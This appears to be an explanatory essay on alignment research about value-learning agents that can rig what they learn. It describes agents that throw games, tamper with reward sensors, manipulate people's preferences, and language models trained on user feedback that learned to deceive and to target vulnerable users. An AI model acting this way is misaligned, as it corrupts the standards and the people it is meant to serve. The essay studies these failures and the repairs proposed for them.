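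An environment, in their setting, describes how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, without saying what the agent does. A learning process is uninfluenceable if we can give each utility function a probability of being correct in each environment and recover the agent's posterior from its beliefs about the environment:

P(U | h) = the sum over environments μ of P(U is correct | μ) × P(μ | h)

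The agent can then learn about its utility function only by finding out which environment it is in. We calculated a posterior from Armstrong's P(C(u) | w) in a similar way, but a world w, unlike an environment, includes the agent's own actions, so correctness in w can depend on them.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. After each complete history h, the agent's weights turn the pool into a single mixture:

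M(h) = the sum over U of P(U | h) × U

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's life, the following average is the same for every policy, or plan of action:

the sum over h of P(h | past, policy) × M(h)

This is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the agent's expected beliefs about its environment. But an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes a good deal.

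### One update rule, three priors

A child is deciding between banking and medicine and can ask one parent, who will give a definite answer that the child accepts as final. The banker function scores 10 whichever parent the child asks, and the doctor function scores 1, because banking rewards are easier to get. The update rule is the same throughout, but Armstrong and colleagues vary what the child believes about its parents:

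| The child's prior | Expected weight on banker after asking mother | Expected weight on banker after asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

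If the parents agree, the career they favor is settled before the child asks, and asking either of them reveals it. If they disagree and the child knows what each will say, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother and scores 10.

The middle case is influenceable, even though both questions lead to the same expected weights. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child that asks its mother hears "banker" and becomes certain that banker is correct. Since this environment is consistent with that answer, banker must have probability 1 in it. A child that asks its father becomes certain of doctor, so by the same reasoning doctor must also have probability 1 in this environment. No assignment of correctness to environments can satisfy both requirements.

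A designer therefore can't tell from the update rule alone whether a process is riggable. Riggability also depends on what the agent believes about the people it will ask.

### Reversing what the agent learns

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what can go wrong in the middle case. A coin flip determines which side the agent plays. If it plays white, its utility function assigns 1 to a win for white, and if it plays black, 1 to a win for black. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that exchanges the two utility functions but not the sides. Each function has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has pressed it wants its own side to lose. Losing is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and loses on purpose.

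This is the same weakness as when a source says the moral option is the easy one. The average weight on each function stays the same, but the agent changes which function goes with which facts.

Their Theorem 4 might seem to rule this out. It states that for any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same mixture after every history, and therefore the same best policies, if we allow a large enough set of environments. For the child with independent parents, the equivalent process looks like this:

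| What the parents would say | The correct utility function |
|---|---|
| Both banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and last rows is the banker function, so the child acts as it did before.

None of these three functions was in the original pool. The last is a compromise, but the other two penalize success in one of the careers, which neither parent would recommend. We can describe the child as learning a fact about its environment only if we allow that fact to be about utility functions that nobody proposed. For the chess agent, we also need environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent pressed the switch. The redescribed agent still throws the game, so having an uninfluenceable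 equivalent doesn't guarantee that the original process learns what its designer intended.

### Losing by every utility function

Suppose again that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, but that asking the mother now lowers the score by 1 under both functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

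A value learner with fixed exchange rates between its utility functions was supposed to avoid choices that are certain to lose utility according to every function it might learn. That argument assumed that the agent's actions don't change the expected weights on those functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never makes such a choice if its learning process is unriggable, which means that this assumption holds.

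Their Theorem 7 adds that every riggable process is close to doing so. A process is riggable exactly when we can replace the functions in its pool, leaving its update rule alone, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices utility with certainty. (The replacement must turn mixtures of the old functions into the same mixtures of the new ones.) The proof starts from two actions, A and B, that lead to different expected utility functions, and gives those functions new scores:

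| | Score for taking A | Score for taking B |
|---|---|---|
| Function the agent expects to have after A | 1 | 2 |
| Function the agent expects to have after B | −1 | 0 |

The agent expects 1 from A and 0 from B, so it takes A, even though B scores 1 more than A in both rows. A riggable agent behaves sensibly only when the scores happen to favor sensible behavior.

The same dependence on the agent's actions explains when we can safely add a constant to a utility function. If we add c to every score in U, the value of a policy rises by:

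c × the expected final weight on U under that policy

If that weight is the same for every policy, all policies gain equally and the agent's choice does not change. If the weight differs between two policies, a large enough constant can reverse the agent's preference between them.

In the hospital example, the ethicist's first answer makes the function she names correct. The agent waits until she is tired because waiting is worth 0.88 and asking her while she is rested is worth 0.8. If we add 0.5 to every score in the sickest-first function, which she names with probability 0.5 when rested and 0.3 when tired, asking her rested gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 1.05. Waiting gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 1.03, so the agent now asks her while she is rested.

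This is a serious defect. Adding a constant doesn't change a cardinal moral theory, so the agent is choosing when to question someone based on a number with no moral meaning.

### Asking too much, too little, or the wrong parent

Armstrong and colleagues also tested these predictions in a small simulation. An agent starts on a grid with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. The first parent the agent visits determines its utility function. If it visits neither, each function keeps a weight of 0.5.

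They compared this agent with a second one, for which the correct function is whatever the mother would say if asked. Both learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The true scores in the table use the mother's answer as the standard:

| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Value it expects | True score | Second agent's score |
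|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the agent already knows what its mother will say, but the banker function doesn't get its full weight until the agent hears her say it, so it makes a detour of four extra moves to ask her. In the second set-up, asking would leave it with the doctor function and a small reward, so it goes straight to the money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

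In the third set-up, the agent asks its father because he is closer. Half the time the parents disagree, and the agent scores −0.3 by the mother's standard. When they agree, it scores 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, so its average score is 2.45.

This last behavior counts as a failure only under the standard the experimenters chose. If "correct" meant the answer of whichever parent the agent asked first, asking the nearer one would be sensible and its true score would be 5.2. The other two failures are harder to excuse, because the needless detour loses 0.4 under both functions, and the agent that refuses to ask ends up with the money when both parents would have told it to become a doctor. The simulation has only 36 states, counting the agent's location and its beliefs, so it illustrates the theory but gives little evidence about whether larger systems would find such strategies.

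### What the agent would have learned

The second agent is an example of a general repair. The designer picks a default policy, here walking east to the mother, and defines the correct utility function as the one the original process would have produced under that policy:

P(U is correct | μ) = the sum over h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(U | h)

What the agent actually does appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable whatever the original was like.

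Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize the utility function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what it should value. If we tell it to maximize the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But we could also tell it to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour *if we had never turned it on*. It could still put a note in the envelope, but the note wouldn't be evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

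Under this repair, the designer must still choose the default policy. The correct answer is the one given by whichever parent, mother or father, would be visited under that policy, so when the parents disagree, the designer's choice determines the child's career. The agent has an ordinary credence about what would have happened under the default, but the designer has stipulated that this fact determines which answer is correct.

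*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this repair with direct learning, in which the agent treats what its user tells it as evidence about the user's intended reward function. In one example, a robot's initial settings reward it for collecting rocks, but its user wants diamonds and will correct the settings if the robot visits. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the settings to reward it for both. A direct learner that trusts the user visits as soon as possible to find out what the user wants. A counterfactual learner that knows how the user makes corrections can work out what the settings would have been after a visit, and collects diamonds.

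Direct learning requires the designer to specify how likely each statement from the user is under each intended reward function. The agent can't estimate this from its own data, because it never observes the intended function. A counterfactual learner can instead study how people's corrections arise, provided they would arise in the same way under the default policy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. Both designs also give the agent a reason to seek information, which it might do by unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation.

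### Testing the three readings

We can test whether a metaethical label affects the agent's behavior by keeping the ethicist and her answers the same and varying only what makes a utility function correct.

Suppose first that her answers are evidence of something already settled, and that tiredness makes her less reliable. When rested, she says "the youngest" with probability 0.9 if youngest-first is correct and 0.1 if sickest-first is. When tired, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45. With equal priors, she again says "the youngest" half the time when rested and 70% of the time when tired. The courier still has a 0.6 chance of reaching the sickest patient.

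If the agent asks her while she is rested, it will have a credence of 0.9 in whichever function she names. If she says "the sickest", sending the dose to the sickest is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and if she says "the youngest", giving it to the youngest is worth 0.9. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the agent asks her while she is tired, "the sickest" leads to an action worth 0.55 and "the youngest" to one worth about 0.68, so asking is worth 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.68, or about 0.64. The agent therefore asks while she is rested. If her answer determined which function was correct, the agent would wait, as before.

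| | Her answer is evidence of something settled | Her answer settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral fact | A truth independent of anyone's attitudes: asks her rested | A truth that depends on the attitude she forms: waits |
| Stipulated fact | Last January's hospital policy: asks her rested | Her first answer: waits |
| Weights | A Bayesian rule with the same probabilities: asks her rested | A rule that gives all the weight to the function she names: waits |

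The agent's behavior changes across a row but not down a column. It depends on whether the agent treats correctness as independent of its actions. Mind-independent moral facts fit the definition of an uninfluenceable process if we count each of Vallinder's pairs of a world and a moral theory as an environment. A stipulated fact about the past also fits, but one about future approval does not, because the agent can affect what people will approve of.

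The agent's probabilities also have to reflect this independence. Suppose there is a mind-independent moral truth and the agent correctly predicts that the tired ethicist will say "the youngest" 70% of the time, but updates on her answer as if she were rested. It then values waiting until she is tired at 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.79, compared with 0.72 for asking her while she is rested. So it waits, although nothing it does can affect the moral truth.

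### Reward as evidence

The agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, could make the same kind of mistake. It treats rewards as evidence about a true utility function that its actions can't change. When it receives reward r in some state, it discards every candidate utility function that doesn't assign exactly r to that state, so the agent's expected utility is also r. Without a further restriction, the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer would.

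Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at chess as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores losing as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, the evidence seems to rule out the first function. The agent therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing, which is more than the 0 it expects from a neutral position, even though losing is probably bad.

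Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing the reward predicted by the agent's model of the world, including its sensors, with the reward predicted by its beliefs about the true utility function. With the rigged sensor, the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the agent's beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of 1/3. The restricted agent may take only actions after which the two predictions give every possible reward the same probability. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The same comparison would detect the misjudged ethicist, since the agent predicts "the youngest" with probability 0.7 but its beliefs about correctness imply 0.5.

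The designer doesn't have to list the ways an agent might tamper with its sensors. But the two predictions must agree whenever the sensors work properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general. In their toy experiment, with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, they could extract a suitable prior from two well-chosen states where the sensor was known to be reliable. The ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with its sensor stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent avoided this, and under most settings the restriction allowed it only states with accurate sensors.

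If the pool of utility functions includes one that equals the observed reward, no reward will ever be evidence against that function, and an agent that gives it enough weight will still have an incentive to tamper with the reward.

Matching predictions also doesn't guarantee accurate evidence. If the two chess functions each had a probability of 0.5, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test, because both rewards would be as likely as before. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. In the model, it gains nothing from this, because it acts only once. An agent that went on to play could gain in the same way as the one that pressed the switch. Everitt and Hutter leave extending the result to a sequence of actions for later work.

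### Moral facts that depend on attitudes

Whether an agent can influence the moral facts that non-objectivists believe in depends on whose attitudes count, and when.

Suppose what most people in the town favor when the agent delivers the dose determines whether sickest-first or youngest-first is correct. Without a publicity campaign, they are equally likely to favor either, so the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. A campaign that raised the probability that they favor youngest-first to 0.9 would raise the agent's expected utility to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96, so the agent would give up as much as 0.16 utility to run it. On this view, the agent isn't deceiving itself, because the campaign really does make treating the youngest right.

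*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same problem for preferences. In its main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it plans for more than two steps. A system that uses his final preferences will convert him even if it plans for a single step.

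A non-objectivist might reply that attitudes produced by manipulation don't count. This seems right about Bob, but it requires an additional standard for which influences are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not provide one, because the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable.

We could instead fix the relevant attitudes before the agent acts. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that the agent doesn't corrupt the source of its values. The agent then can't make an outcome better by changing people's minds about it. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the agent starts, it will keep showing them to him, and will reconvert him if he recovers.

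The agent may even push people away from the attitudes it serves. Another of their examples concerns Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he would then score each step at −10. The agent's actions affect Derek but not the standard it follows. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from gaining by changing what counts as correct, but the agent may still gain by changing people for other reasons.

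One version of the counterfactual repair uses the preferences Bob would have had without the AI system. This allows for his natural development but does not count any improvement the system might help him make. Carroll and colleagues also consider accepting only policies that are at least as good as inaction under all of Bob's possible preferences, which in his case leaves only inaction. They compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

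### Learning preferences while changing them

Many current models of value learning assume, as they need to, that the agent's actions don't affect which utility function is correct. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant work towards a goal that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the goal from a fixed distribution before the game starts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence in advance. The correct utility function can therefore change any number of times and still be uninfluenceable, as long as the assistant has no effect on the changes.

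Influencing the evidence can also be harmless. The robots in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steer people into situations where the people's actions reveal more about their goals. If the steering doesn't change those goals, it is like asking the ethicist a clearer question.

Evidence and goals are harder to tell apart in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Researchers reworded the questions they asked people so that the answers would better fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. One rewording produced learned reward functions that matched the intended ones better, but another didn't do so consistently. A rewording improves the evidence if it only helps people express what they want, but if it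 changes what they want, the algorithm fits better partly because the goals it is trying to learn have changed.

When the feedback itself is the target, a system can learn to manipulate whoever gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. This shows that training can produce such strategies without anyone programming them in, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often the strategies would work on real people.

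Influence can also build up without a system planning for it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs and values, reinforce them in conversation, and then learn from the result. The paper offers real-world evidence of the loop, but the claim that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs is still a hypothesis. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry that personal assistants may lock in users' values that would otherwise have changed with experience.

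In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people often form preferences while choosing and answering questions. For example, more people favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing something can also make people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which is when a value learner has most reason to ask.

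If they are right, there may be no settled preference for the agent to discover before it asks. A designer could still use the answer people would have given under a default procedure, but that procedure would partly create the preference it measures. Letting people correct the agent as it learns doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. To make such a process uninfluenceable, the designer would have to specify in advance which of people's future corrections should count.
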